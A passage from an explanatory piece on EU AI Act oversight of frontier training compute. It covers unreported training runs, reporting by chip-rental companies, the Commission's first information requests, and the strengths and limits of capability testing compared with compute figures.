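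None of this helps with a training run that the regulator doesn't know about, because there is no reported figure to check. Monitoring clusters matters for this reason, and companies that rent out chips could help with it. They know how many chips a customer used and for how long, and could report this without seeing the customer's code or data.

The Commission sent its first formal requests for information under the EU AI Act on 29 August 2026, according to Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*. Some concerned safety and security, and others went to more than 30 companies that hadn't published adequate summaries of their training data. Mondaq doesn't mention any request about training compute. Providers can be fined for incorrect or misleading answers to these requests, which gives them a reason to be careful with their numbers even if the Commission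 can't verify them exactly.

Capability tests address a different problem from measurement error. They can identify a capable model that falls below the compute line because it was distilled or unusually efficient, or clear a wasteful one that falls above it. The Commission can demand access to a model for testing, and the implementing rules on EUR-Lex require each decision to specify the technical means and the time limit. But tests are slower and more expensive than asking for a compute figure, and they have their own errors, as GPT-6 Astra's two very different scores on the same benchmark showed. They also require an existing model. If a danger could arise during training or internal use, before any test, the planned compute is one of the few warnings a regulator can get in time.
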